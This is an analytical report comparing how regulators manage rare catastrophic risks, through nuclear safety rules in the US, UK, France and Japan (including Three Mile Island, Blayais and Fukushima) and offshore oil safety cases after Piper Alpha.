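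Much the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. A relief valve stuck open there too, and the operators cut back the emergency water, but the reactor was at low power and they closed a backup valve in time. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, recommended in early 1978 that the company warn its customers, but it had not done so by the time of the accident. The hazard was foreseeable, and the failure was in passing on what some people already knew.

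President Carter's commission of inquiry, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, blamed training, procedures and attitudes more than hardware. The NRC then required better instruments and control rooms, more training on simulators, and emergency plans for the area within about ten miles of each plant. It also returned to Rasmussen's method, and in 1988 asked every operator to search its plants systematically for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident.

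### How safe is safe enough

In 1986 the NRC set two numerical goals for public health. A reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living beside it already face, and no more than 0.1% to the risk of fatal cancer among people within ten miles. Because these risks are hard to calculate, the commissioners also endorsed a simpler benchmark in 1990, a core-damage frequency below one in 10,000 per reactor-year. Neither the goals nor the benchmark is a legal limit on individual plants.

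Britain's Health and Safety Executive published limits on risk in 1988, after a public inquiry into the planned Sizewell B reactor recommended them. Under these limits, no member of the public should face a chance of death above one in 10,000 a year from a large industrial plant, or one in 100,000 a year from a new nuclear station. Regulators seldom ask for further reductions when the risk is below one in a million a year. Between that level and the limit, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means making every improvement unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

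Gross disproportion is a stricter standard than an ordinary cost-benefit test. Suppose a stronger flood barrier would prevent £1 million of expected harm over a plant's life. An ordinary cost-benefit test would justify spending up to £1 million on it. British officials told the Sizewell inquiry that the acceptable ratio of cost to benefit might be as high as ten where the public faced high risks. At that ratio, the operator would have to build the barrier even if it cost £9 million.

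The two systems also place the burden of proof on different parties. Once an American plant meets the standard of "adequate protection", the NRC must generally show that a further improvement would add substantially to safety and be worth its cost, whereas a British operator must show that an improvement is not worth making. Since evidence on rare accidents is scarce, this difference may matter more than the numerical risk targets.

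British regulators also have a target for large accidents. The chance of an accident that kills 100 or more people should be below one in 100,000 a year at each site, and ideally below one in ten million. The American goals cover only the risk to individuals near the plant. An accident that gave few people a dangerous dose but emptied whole towns for years, as Fukushima did in 2011, would add little to that risk.

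France has relied more on repeated technical review than on risk limits. State-owned EDF runs all the country's power reactors, and every ten years it must re-examine each one and bring it closer to the standard of newer designs. Until 2025, a separate technical institute carried out its own analyses and gave the regulator an opinion, which the institute usually published. A 2024 law merged the institute and the regulator into a single authority from January 2025. The government wanted faster decisions, while opponents, including many of the institute's staff, feared that experts would find it harder to disagree with the regulator in public.

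EDF's reactors share a few standard designs, so a lesson from one plant is easy to apply to the rest, but a defect can affect many at once. EDF found corrosion cracks in the pipes of one reactor in late 2021. At one point the following summer, inspections and repairs, together with routine maintenance, kept more than half the fleet out of service.

### Peer inspection

The Kemeny commission also told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, as a non-profit with the mission of achieving the highest levels of safety and reliability, as Bowen and Ponangi (2026), in *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator*, note. Its main programme works like this:

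1. About every two years, INPO staff and experienced employees of other utilities spend around two weeks at a plant. They watch people work as well as reading the records.
2. The team compares what it saw with INPO's standards and presents its findings to the company's chief executive. The company commits to specific improvements, and the next team checks them.
3. INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Chief executives learn how their plants compare at a private annual meeting, in front of the people whose opinion they probably care about most.
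4. The utilities' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums.
5. If a company still resists, INPO can go to its board of directors. The NRC can order the plant to shut.

*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, is the classic account of peer inspection in the nuclear industry. The title refers to executives' belief after Three Mile Island that another bad accident at any plant could end the whole industry. This gave well-run companies a reason to put pressure on badly run ones. They also had the knowledge to do so, because a visiting shift supervisor can often see problems that a government inspector with a checklist would miss.

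Rees also shows how much INPO's peer pressure depended on the regulator. INPO's inspectors criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the owner did little. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left.

Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per American reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a decade later. Reactors also ran more of the time, and their output rose from under 60% of the maximum in 1980 to about 90% by the early 2000s, so better management seems to have paid for itself. But the NRC's new rules, better simulators and growing experience all came in the same years. Because every American nuclear utility joined INPO, Rees had no non-members to compare with members. INPO probably deserves a good part of the credit, but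 nobody can say how much.

Peer inspection has two further weaknesses. INPO keeps its plant reports confidential so that people will speak frankly, but this means outsiders can't check its work. Peer inspection also depends on companies believing that an accident at one would hurt them all. At a private meeting of former NRC commissioners and senior staff in February 2026, one participant told Bowen and Ponangi's centre that many reactor start-ups disdained INPO and were unwilling to join. If that is right, peer inspection will be weakest among the companies with the least operating experience.

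### Capped and pooled liability

The companies also share the cost of accidents through insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, each large American plant must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million for each reactor it owns, in yearly instalments. Together the two layers provide roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what to do. The scheme runs until 2065.

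The pool eases the problem of firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause. A company with 20 reactors would owe about $3 billion for an accident at another company's plant, which gives it a good reason to care how other plants are run. But the company that had the accident would pay the same per reactor as every other company, so the pool does little to reward careful operators. The prospect of losing the plant is probably a stronger deterrent.

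The cap also leaves the largest losses with victims or taxpayers. Claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island came to about $71 million, well within the private insurance. Compensation for Fukushima has already reached several times $16 billion. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office valued the implied subsidy at less than 1% of the cost of power from a new reactor, but the accuracy of that estimate depends on the accident probabilities it used.

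### The record against the benchmark

Three accidents have melted the cores of large power reactors: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. This count excludes military and experimental reactors and smaller fuel melts. Balch's *NRC Proposes Key Changes to Reactor Licensing Regulations* (2026) puts US experience at almost 4,000 reactor-years by the end of 2025.

| | Reactor-years | Accidents | Observed rate | 95% range for the true rate |
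|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 20,000 | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300 |
| United States | 4,000 | 1 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 720 |

If every reactor in the world had exactly met the American benchmark, there would have been two accidents on average, with about a one-in-three chance of three or more. The actual record of three accidents is therefore compatible with the benchmark. Counting melted reactors instead gives five, because three melted at Fukushima, and the chance of five or more would be only about 5%. Counting accidents seems more appropriate because one tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns, but it hides the fact that assessing reactors one at a time misses disasters that damage several at once.

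The figures also mix very different reactors. Chernobyl's design was unstable at low power and had no Western-style containment, so it is poor evidence about American or French plants. But if we excluded every accident that had a special explanation, there would be none left to count.

National records are too short to rank the regulators. France has had no melt in its present fleet, but some fuel melted in older gas-cooled reactors at Saint-Laurent in 1969 and 1980. France's record looks better or worse than the American one depending on whether those accidents are counted. The United States would need about 30,000 reactor-years without a melt to show with 95% confidence that its reactors meet the benchmark, which would take its present fleet more than 300 years.

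Near misses provide more data. For each serious event at an American plant, the NRC estimates the chance that it would have led to core damage. The worst case this century, at about six in 1,000, was at Davis-Besse again. In 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold the pressure. The NRC had let the owner postpone the inspection that would have revealed the hole, and its own Inspector General concluded that it did so largely out of concern for the owner's finances.

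The NRC's reports up to the early 2020s list no later event above one in 1,000, and most of the earlier events above that level date from before the mid-1980s. This is the best evidence that American reactors became safer after Three Mile Island, but it isn't conclusive, because the scores come from the same risk models that might omit the next accident.

### What nuclear precaution cost

Supporters of nuclear power object that these safety measures did too much harm by limiting the number of reactors built. According to the White House's *Executive Order 14300* (2025), the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed. Very few have followed, and power companies instead burned coal and gas, which produce pollution that kills people every year.

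Regulation was only one of the causes. No American reactor ordered between 1974 and the Three Mile Island accident was ever finished, and the cancellations began before the accident, as interest rates rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had forecast. Still, some of the rules do seem to have done little to improve safety. The NRC now accepts that some of the design changes it had to approve at the new Vogtle reactors in Georgia "may not have been important to safety", according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

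The best measurement of the trade-off comes from Germany, which closed eight of its 17 reactors after Fukushima and the rest by 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data on power plants to estimate which ones would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports mostly filled the gap. In their 2019 working paper, they estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution and a total cost of $12 billion a year. In the version published in 2022, they lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, with deaths from air pollution still accounting for most of it.

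The deaths from that pollution far exceed any plausible accident toll. If Germany had kept ten more reactors running and they had melted down at the world rate of one per 6,700 reactor-years, it would have had a meltdown about every 670 years. Each meltdown would have to kill over 700,000 people to match the deaths from pollution, or about 250,000 at the highest meltdown rate consistent with the world's operating record. UN agencies projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed to Chernobyl, and estimates for the whole of Europe run to tens of thousands.

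The pollution deaths were estimated with a model, and the gap would have narrowed as Germany built more wind and solar power. Judged by lives lost, the phase-out still looks like a serious mistake. But it isn't good evidence against safety regulation in general, because closing a working reactor is very different from inspecting it or making its owner add a pump. The case against strict licensing has to rest on reactors that were never built, and their number is much harder to estimate.

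Britain has had the same argument. In November 2025 a government taskforce under the economist John Fingleton concluded that British nuclear regulation had become too complicated and too risk-averse. It recommended interpreting the duty to reduce risk more proportionately.

### The American overhaul

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 in May 2025. It gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations and called for fixed licensing deadlines, including an 18-month deadline for new reactors, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). A year later, the NRC had finished five of its 27 planned rules and proposed another seven, according to ANS's *Nuclear EOs* (2026).

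The largest proposal came on July 1, 2026, and runs to 553 pages, with 17 measures on subjects from siting to quality control. In the NRC's announcement (2026), its chairman, Ho Nieh, promised to remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism." Supporters point out that the old rules assumed large water-cooled reactors, so developers of small or unconventional ones must apply for one exemption after another. The NRC expects the proposal to save itself and the industry up to $1.86 billion, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). In July, Nieh hoped to send the commissioners a final rule around the end of the year or early in 2027, slightly later than the order's deadline.

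The important change for rare accidents is a set of probability thresholds. Operators would use traditional, deliberately pessimistic methods to analyse events that start at least once in 10,000 reactor-years. They could use realistic assumptions for events between one in 10,000 and one in a million, and would not normally have to analyse rarer events. Operators could also make some changes to a plant without asking first, if each change raised the frequency of core damage by less than one in two million and the total frequency stayed below one in 10,000. An operator whose plant starts at one in 50,000 could in theory make 160 such changes before reaching the limit.

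These thresholds make sense where the estimates are good. The draft guidance adds a safeguard by using the upper end of the uncertainty range. But for the rarest floods and earthquakes, analysts have to extrapolate from much more common ones.

The most useful critique came from the NRC's own Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a body of independent experts required by Congress. In a July letter, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the committee supported the overhaul "at a high level" but warned that the breadth and speed of the work could leave contradictions, and that removing prescriptive rules might introduce new weaknesses. The draft guidance treats compliance with the existing rules as proof of adequate defence in depth. The committee accepted this for large water-cooled reactors but saw no reason to assume it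 for new designs with unfamiliar coolants and little operating history. It also found that the guidance on plant changes gives operators few criteria for judging whether they have kept enough defence in depth.

On the same day, the NRC proposed to drop the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable" but keep the maximum dose limits. McDermott (2026) quotes a former State Department official who called the principle a "moving target" (*As Trump boosts nuclear power*). Others wanted the NRC to keep the principle and clarify what "reasonable" means. The change mostly concerns routine exposure, so it matters less for catastrophes, but it takes American practice further from Britain's.

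In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes as the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order. The rule lets companies support a commercial application with test data and safety analyses from reactors that the Energy Department or the Pentagon has already authorised, which should avoid repeating good work. Applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

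Critics worry about the quality of the borrowed evidence. Bowen and Ponangi report that an administration official told the NRC to "rubber-stamp" designs from the Energy Department. The October rule does not go that far. But a former official at their meeting said the Energy Department publishes far less about its reviews than the NRC does and can change its requirements without public debate.

In November 2026, the NRC issued a rule directing the advisory committee to focus on safety-significant issues, especially "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. Nieh said the change puts the members' expertise where it matters most, and the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, also supported it, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The rule will take effect on February 1, 2027 unless serious objections arrive by December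 17.

Gayed (2026), an investment writer who welcomes the rule, sets out its details in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*. The committee will no longer have to review licence renewals, of which 85 are coming up, or to review the NRC's whole safety research programme every three years. It also cannot start general studies without the commissioners' approval. The change to renewals matters less, since most are fairly routine, although the July proposal would double their length to 40 years and France re-examines its reactors every ten. The limit on studies seems more worrying, because independent experts are most useful against rare disasters when they can raise a danger that nobody has asked them about.

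Many critics accept that the NRC needed reform and object chiefly to its loss of independence. The president removed Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025, many experienced staff have left, and the White House now reviews the NRC's rules before they become final. *Why the US must protect the independence of its nuclear regulator* (Burns, Macfarlane and Meserve, 2025), written by three former NRC chairs, warns of dangerous consequences. *Trump is Gutting the NRC. Nuclear Deployment Will Face the Consequences* (Burns, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) supports building many more reactors and argues that a weakened regulator will make them harder to build, because the public has to trust the regulator.

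Some legal protection remains, because only the commissioners can issue a reactor licence, as Breakthrough Journal's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* points out. But they cannot refuse a licence to a reactor that meets the requirements. Whoever controls the requirements therefore has much of the power, so White House review of the rules is a bigger change than it may appear.

One of the former officials at the February meeting saw no immediate danger but expected problems later, when the people responsible would have left government. Those problems would be slow to show up in the accident record. If the reforms made every American reactor ten times more likely to melt down, raising the rate from one in 50,000 to one in 5,000 per reactor-year, the present fleet would still have about a 69% chance of running for another 20 years without a meltdown.

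## Flooding at Blayais and Fukushima

Most large reactors stand beside a river or the sea because they need a lot of cooling water. A flood can reach the pumps, backup generators and switchboards of every reactor on a site at once. Flood defences turned out to be too low at Blayais in France in 1999, where no radiation was released, and at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, where three cores melted.

### The storm of December 1999

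The Blayais plant has four reactors on the Gironde estuary, north of Bordeaux. On the evening of December 27, 1999, a storm with winds of up to 200 km/h raised the water level in the estuary and drove waves over the plant's dyke. According to *Results of the Reassessment of the Protection of French Nuclear Power Plants* (Vial and Rebour, 2007), the water ran into cable trenches without watertight covers, flowed through underground galleries, and burst open a fire door into an electrical building. At the first reactor, the flooding disabled two of the four pumps that carry heat away to the estuary. At the first two reactors, it also disabled the pumps that would have injected water into the core after a pipe break. Either of the first reactor's two remaining heat-removal pumps could provide all the cooling it needed, so the plant kept its cooling. Flooded roads and fallen trees kept help from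 reaching the plant until about 2 a.m.

EDF already knew that the dyke was too low. It stood 5.2 metres above sea level on the estuary side, and EDF planned to raise it to 5.7 metres in 2002. Even the higher dyke might have let water in, because the designers had not considered high water and large waves together. The French nuclear regulator, ASN, had inspected the plant's protection against external hazards, including floods, less than seven weeks before the storm.

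### How rare a 1,000-year flood is

French rules required coastal plants to withstand the highest tide combined with a storm surge expected once in 1,000 years. That may sound remote, but a plant runs for decades. The chance of at least one 1,000-year flood in 40 years is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{1000}\right)^{40} \approx 0.039$$

or about 4%. For 19 sites, the number in France, the chance that at least one gets such a flood is about 53% if the floods are independent. If a flood above the design height would melt the core, a 1,000-year standard also allows ten times the American benchmark for core damage from all causes.

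The French design flood was rarer than one in 1,000 years, because the surge had to coincide with the highest tide. But Vial and Rebour note that nobody had calculated how much rarer, and French records were too short to estimate surges beyond the 1,000-year level. The formula also covers only the kind of flood the designers considered, and at Blayais they had left out waves.

### What France rebuilt

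EDF and the regulator re-examined every nuclear site in France. The old rules covered five causes of flooding: rivers, dam failures, tides, storm surges and tsunamis. The review added eight more, including waves, heavy rain, rising groundwater and burst cooling pipes, and combined them into 21 flood scenarios. Ten of the 19 sites were at risk of water covering the ground around the reactor buildings. Nine could lose their connection to the grid, and eight could be cut off from outside help.

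EDF sealed the basements of the safety buildings at every plant and raised dykes or built walls where the review called for them. All but two sites got a flood warning system. EDF also rewrote its accident procedures, which had generally assumed that only one reactor would be in trouble at a time.

*Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs 2012) puts the cost of the French work at €110 million over seven years, or about €6 million per site. In 2023 the Japanese government estimated the total cost of the Fukushima accident at 23.4 trillion yen (about €150 billion at the time). If an accident in France would cost as much, the work pays for itself if it reduces the chance of one, over the remaining life of all the plants, by one in 1,400.

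The work was slow, however. In its *Complementary safety assessments*, carried out after Fukushima, the regulator ASN gave EDF until 2014 to finish it, 15 years after the flood. Inspectors also found that several sites needed to maintain their watertight barriers better. At some plants, water only slightly above the design level could still have cut off all electrical power.

### What the operator of Fukushima knew

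On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut all the power lines to Fukushima Daiichi, where three of the six reactors were running. The backup diesel generators started as intended. About 45 minutes later a tsunami roughly 13 metres high struck the plant. The water was 4 to 5 metres deep around most of the seaward side of the main buildings, according to *Results of the investigation regarding tsunami arrived in Fukushima Daiichi* (2011) by the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The tsunami destroyed the seawater pumps and disabled all but one of the 12 generators in service. It also flooded the batteries of two reactors. The three cores melted over the next few days, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

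TEPCO had designed the plant for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height a wave from Chile had reached on that coast in 1960. In 2002 it raised the figure to 5.7 metres, using a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. The main buildings stood at 10 metres. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), did not review the new figure or update the plant's licensing documents.

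In the same year, the government's earthquake research headquarters estimated a 20% chance within 30 years of a magnitude 8.2 earthquake somewhere along the Japan Trench, including the stretch off Fukushima. In March 2008 TEPCO applied this forecast to the plant and calculated that water could reach 15.7 metres, according to Japan's Association for the Study of Failure. Geologists had meanwhile found sediment from a great tsunami in 869 and concluded that such waves struck the region about once every thousand years. TEPCO also modelled the 869 tsunami and calculated a height of about 9 metres.

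Acton and Hibbs describe the 15-metre result as a simulation of the 869 earthquake, but TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* lists two separate calculations. The simulation of the 869 earthquake gave a wave of 9 metres, which the physical evidence supported. The 15-metre result came from modelling an earthquake that nobody had ever recorded off Fukushima. A 9-metre wave would have threatened the seawater pumps but probably left the main buildings dry.

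| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| June 2008 | TEPCO engineers report the 15.7-metre result to Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear executive | Muto approves asking the civil engineers' society to review its method |
| Late 2008 | TEPCO receives a draft paper on the 869 tsunami and models it | It later asks the society to consider this tsunami too |
| June 2009 | The tsunami expert Yukinobu Okamura tells a government panel that ignoring the 869 tsunami is unacceptable | NISA tells TEPCO to respond appropriately as research progresses |
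| 2009–10 | TEPCO looks for sediment from 869 and finds none in the south of the prefecture | It submits a paper in January 2011 |
| March 7, 2011 | TEPCO shows NISA the 15.7-metre result | The tsunami strikes four days later |

### Onagawa and Tokai

The Onagawa plant was closer to the epicentre, and the tsunami there was also about 13 metres high. But its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it at 14.8 metres. The earthquake lowered the ground by about a metre, but the site stayed just above the water. All three reactors shut down safely, and hundreds of local people took shelter at the plant.

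Tohoku Electric's early estimate of the tsunami height at Onagawa was only about 3 metres. Colleagues credit the plant's extra height largely to Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president who knew the region's history and had the 869 tsunami in mind. At Fukushima, TEPCO had cut a 35-metre bluff down to 10 metres, partly to reach firmer rock and partly to make it cheaper to pump seawater. Onagawa also benefited because one of its five power lines survived the earthquake.

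The owner of Tokai-2, a plant about 100 miles south of Fukushima, had recently built a wall around two pits that held seawater pumps, but had sealed the pipe openings in only one of them. The unsealed pit flooded, and the plant lost one of its three backup generators. The other two kept working because the sealed pit stayed dry. Acton and Hibbs think that Tokai-2 would almost certainly have lost all three without the flood-protection work.

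Onagawa, Tokai-2 and Fukushima Daiichi had the same regulator, NISA, so the regulator cannot explain why only Onagawa and Tokai-2 survived the tsunami. Their owners had gone further than NISA required. TEPCO, which owned Fukushima Daiichi, had not, so a stricter regulator would have mattered most there.

### Whether hindsight exaggerates the warnings

TEPCO's defenders argue that the warnings look clear only because people now know which ones were right. This argument has considerable merit. Two months before the disaster, government scientists repeated a forecast of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Miyagi, north of Fukushima, but the actual earthquake released nearly 180 times as much energy. According to TEPCO's timeline, the paper on the 869 tsunami itself called for more surveys before anyone settled on a model. Acton and Hibbs accept that red flags are easier to spot afterwards, and say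 only that better methods "might" have predicted the disaster.

In 2025 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former TEPCO executives on charges of criminal negligence over the Fukushima disaster. Such charges require strong proof that the defendants could have foreseen the disaster. In 2022 the court had ruled that the government was not liable for compensation. The majority reasoned that a seawall based on TEPCO's 2008 tsunami calculation would probably have failed anyway, because the real tsunami was larger and came from a different direction. One judge dissented, arguing that the authorities could also have required watertight buildings.

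The documents support the hindsight argument on the size of the earthquake, but not as an excuse for how TEPCO handled its own modeling result. The government's forecast implied that the earthquake it described had about a 6% chance of occurring in 30 years on any particular stretch of the trench, or roughly one in 500 a year. If such an earthquake would have flooded the plant, as TEPCO's model indicated, then even if TEPCO had thought the forecast only 10% likely to be right, the risk would have been one in 5,000 a year, twice the American benchmark.

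Given those numbers, doubts about the forecast justified more research, but they didn't justify leaving the generators unprotected in the meantime. TEPCO could have installed watertight doors and put a spare generator on higher ground without knowing the exact height of the wave. It had also had its own near miss in 1991, when seawater from a leaking pipe disabled a backup generator in a basement at Fukushima Daiichi. Criticism of TEPCO for taking three years to show NISA the 15.7-metre result is also hard to dismiss as hindsight.

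### Capture of the regulator

NISA belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Retired officials often took jobs with the power companies, and the agency's technical support body borrowed experts from industry. In the month before the accident, NISA allowed the oldest reactor at Fukushima Daiichi to run for another ten years after a review that focused on ageing equipment and did not reassess the tsunami risk.

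Japan's parliament, the National Diet, set up an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor and former science adviser to the government. *The official report of the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, published in 2012, called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It described their relationship as a typical case of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the interests of the industry it oversees. For example, NISA told operators that they did not need to plan for a long loss of all power, then asked them to write the justification. The commission also found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the buildings could cut off all electricity.

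Kurokawa's preface to the English edition also blamed Japanese culture, including deference to authority, but Onagawa and Tokai-2 are good evidence against that explanation. NISA's place inside a ministry isn't a full explanation either, because France's regulator also answered to the industry minister, jointly with the environment minister, until 2006. France and Japan differed more clearly in their technical work. French government experts examined EDF's flood studies in detail, whereas a senior NISA official told Acton and Hibbs that the agency had neither commissioned nor reviewed any study of how far a tsunami would run up at Fukushima Daiichi.

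Japan could also learn from its own accidents. After an earthquake shook TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 2007, the company built an earthquake-resistant emergency centre at Fukushima Daiichi, which proved invaluable in 2011. Japanese experts knew about Blayais but did not rigorously re-examine their own plants' flood defences. The Blayais flood happened in France, so France's later record may reflect the effect of a frightening near miss more than foresight.

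### What regulators changed after 2011

The European Union organised "stress tests" of its nuclear plants. Operators worked out how far an earthquake, a flood or a loss of power and cooling could exceed the design before the reactor lost its essential protections. National regulators checked the results, and experts from other countries then reviewed the regulators' reports. The European Commission estimated in 2012 that the resulting improvements would cost €10 billion to €25 billion. Since 2014 European law has required a similar peer review of a chosen safety topic at least every six years.

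ASN used the results to require a "hard core" of reinforced equipment at each plant that could keep working in events more severe than the plant was designed for. In 2017 it also ordered EDF to shut all four reactors at Tricastin until the company had strengthened a canal embankment that might have collapsed in an earthquake and flooded the site. The shutdown immediately cost EDF money, although no such accident had ever happened.

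In the United States, a task force of NRC staff recommended changes in July 2011. The following March the commissioners ordered every plant to keep portable pumps and generators ready for extreme events and to install better gauges in spent fuel pools. They also ordered stronger vents for reactors of the Fukushima type. The NRC then had plants recalculate their flood and earthquake hazards, and at most sites at least one flood hazard was greater than the design allowed for. But in 2019 the commissioners voted three to two against a general requirement to protect the emergency equipment against the recalculated hazards, leaving the NRC to decide case by case.

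Japan replaced NISA in 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the environment ministry. Existing reactors must meet its stricter 2013 rules before restarting. By October 2026, 15 had done so, according to Nippon.com's *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026). They include a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa that restarted in January 2026, TEPCO's first since the disaster. Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026) reports that another reactor there will return more than a year late because TEPCO is behind schedule on a required counter-terrorism facility.

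The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in 2019 that the long shutdown had raised electricity prices, which led people to heat their homes less and caused at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014. That is more than any official estimate of deaths from the accident's radiation, although the evacuation also killed many elderly and sick people.

The new regulator has not approved every reactor. In 2024 it rejected one at Tsuruga because a fault underneath might be active, the first rejection under the new rules. At Hamaoka, Chubu Electric falsified earthquake data in its restart application. An independent committee found that staff had felt pressured by senior managers to manipulate the data, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). The regulator announced in July 2026 that the company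 had also tried to hide data after the investigation began. In September the company withdrew its application, and its president and chairman resigned. Acton and Hibbs had singled out Chubu in 2012 for strengthening Hamaoka against earthquakes more than the rules required.

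## Offshore oil: safety cases and prescriptive rules

An offshore platform keeps oil and gas at high pressure close to where its crew sleeps, and outside help may be hours away. Small leaks are fairly common, but few ignite, and very few have destroyed a platform. Britain, Norway and the United States have regulated this danger in different ways, while many of the same companies drilled in all three. Offshore oil therefore allows a more direct comparison of regulatory traditions than nuclear power does, although the three countries count accidents differently.

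### Piper Alpha

On the evening of July 6, 1988, a pump stopped on Piper Alpha, a platform about 120 miles northeast of Aberdeen. The night shift started the spare, not knowing that the day shift had removed its pressure-relief valve for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate that was not leak-tight. The platform had a permit-to-work system, in which signed forms record what equipment is out of service, but nobody told the night shift about the valve at the handover. Gas escaped and exploded at about 10 p.m.

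The crew might have survived a single explosion. But the blast disabled the fire-control systems, and two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil and gas into pipelines they shared with Piper Alpha, which fed the fire (Paterson 2011, *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*). Piper Alpha's manager did not try to organise an escape. Most of the dead had gathered in the accommodation block to wait for helicopters, and smoke killed them there. Of the 226 people on board, 165 died, along with two rescuers.

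Government inspectors had visited the platform in June 1987 and again in June 1988, weeks before the disaster. Their findings were in "striking contrast" to what the public inquiry heard, according to Oil & Gas Journal (1990). Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, called the inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use".

Cullen also thought that the inspectors had been checking the wrong things. Britain had chosen detailed offshore rules after a drilling rig sank in 1965, killing 13. Officials took until 1980 to finish 11 sets of regulations, and the rules on controlling wells came last, when some of the largest fields were already producing. In Cullen's view, such rules encouraged companies to check their compliance instead of searching their own platforms for dangers. Rules about single components also did not cover interactions between components, which had destroyed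 Piper Alpha.

In 1972 a government committee had already made similar criticisms of workplace safety law on land, and Parliament moved to goal-setting rules there two years later. Offshore, the Energy Department kept its rulebook and remained responsible for both licensing oil production and enforcing safety rules. After Cullen reported in 1990, the government accepted all 106 of his recommendations and moved responsibility for offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) (Barrell, 1992).

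Cullen had also found that the old inspectorate was short of staff and poorly trained. Britain therefore changed the form of the rules, the regulator and its resources at about the same time, so it is hard to credit any later improvement to the safety case alone. Piper Alpha is also weaker evidence against prescriptive rules than it would be if inspectors had enforced them well.

### How a safety case works

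The idea came from the British nuclear industry, which formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, who examine their recent spread to AI companies. The offshore version took effect in 1993, and by November 1995 operators had completed the change, as Baily (1996), in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, reports. It works as follows:

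1. The operator lists every hazard that could cause a major accident on that particular platform, such as a gas leak, a blowout or a collision with a ship.
2. For each hazard, it argues that its equipment and procedures make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, the standard that British reactors must also meet.
3. It supplies the evidence, including test records, engineering calculations and the results of drills.
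4. HSE's specialists challenge the argument. The platform cannot operate until they accept it.
5. The operator revises the case when the platform changes, and any material change needs HSE's acceptance again. An operator that ignores the procedures in its own safety case can face prosecution.

One branch of such an argument, for an imaginary platform, deals with a gas leak. The operator's main claim is that a leak near the compressors will not kill people in the living quarters.

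| Supporting claim | Evidence | A question HSE might ask |
|---|---|---|
| A serious leak happens only once in ten years | Inspection records for pipes and seals | Do the records include the pipes that are hardest to reach? |
| Detectors and valves cut off the gas, failing one time in 50 | Monthly tests | Did anyone test the valves at full pressure? |
| Gas that keeps escaping ignites one time in 20 | Certificates for spark-proof equipment | What tools do maintenance crews bring in? |
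| The quarters protect the crew from a fire, failing one time in 10 | Fire tests on the walls | Can people get out if the main stairway is burning? |

Multiplying these gives the chance of a fire that breaks into the quarters:

$$0.1 \times 0.02 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 10^{-5}$$

or one in 100,000 a year. Suppose the fire would kill all 100 people on board and the platform has 20 years left to run. The expected loss is 0.02 lives, worth £40,000 at £2 million per life. Even if the operator must spend up to ten times the benefit, it can refuse to build a £1 million fire wall.

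Now suppose corrosion makes the valves stick one time in five. The risk is then ten times higher, so the operator should spend up to £4 million to remove it. The wall becomes compulsory if it would remove most of the risk. But the safety case will still contain the old figure until someone checks the valves and updates it.

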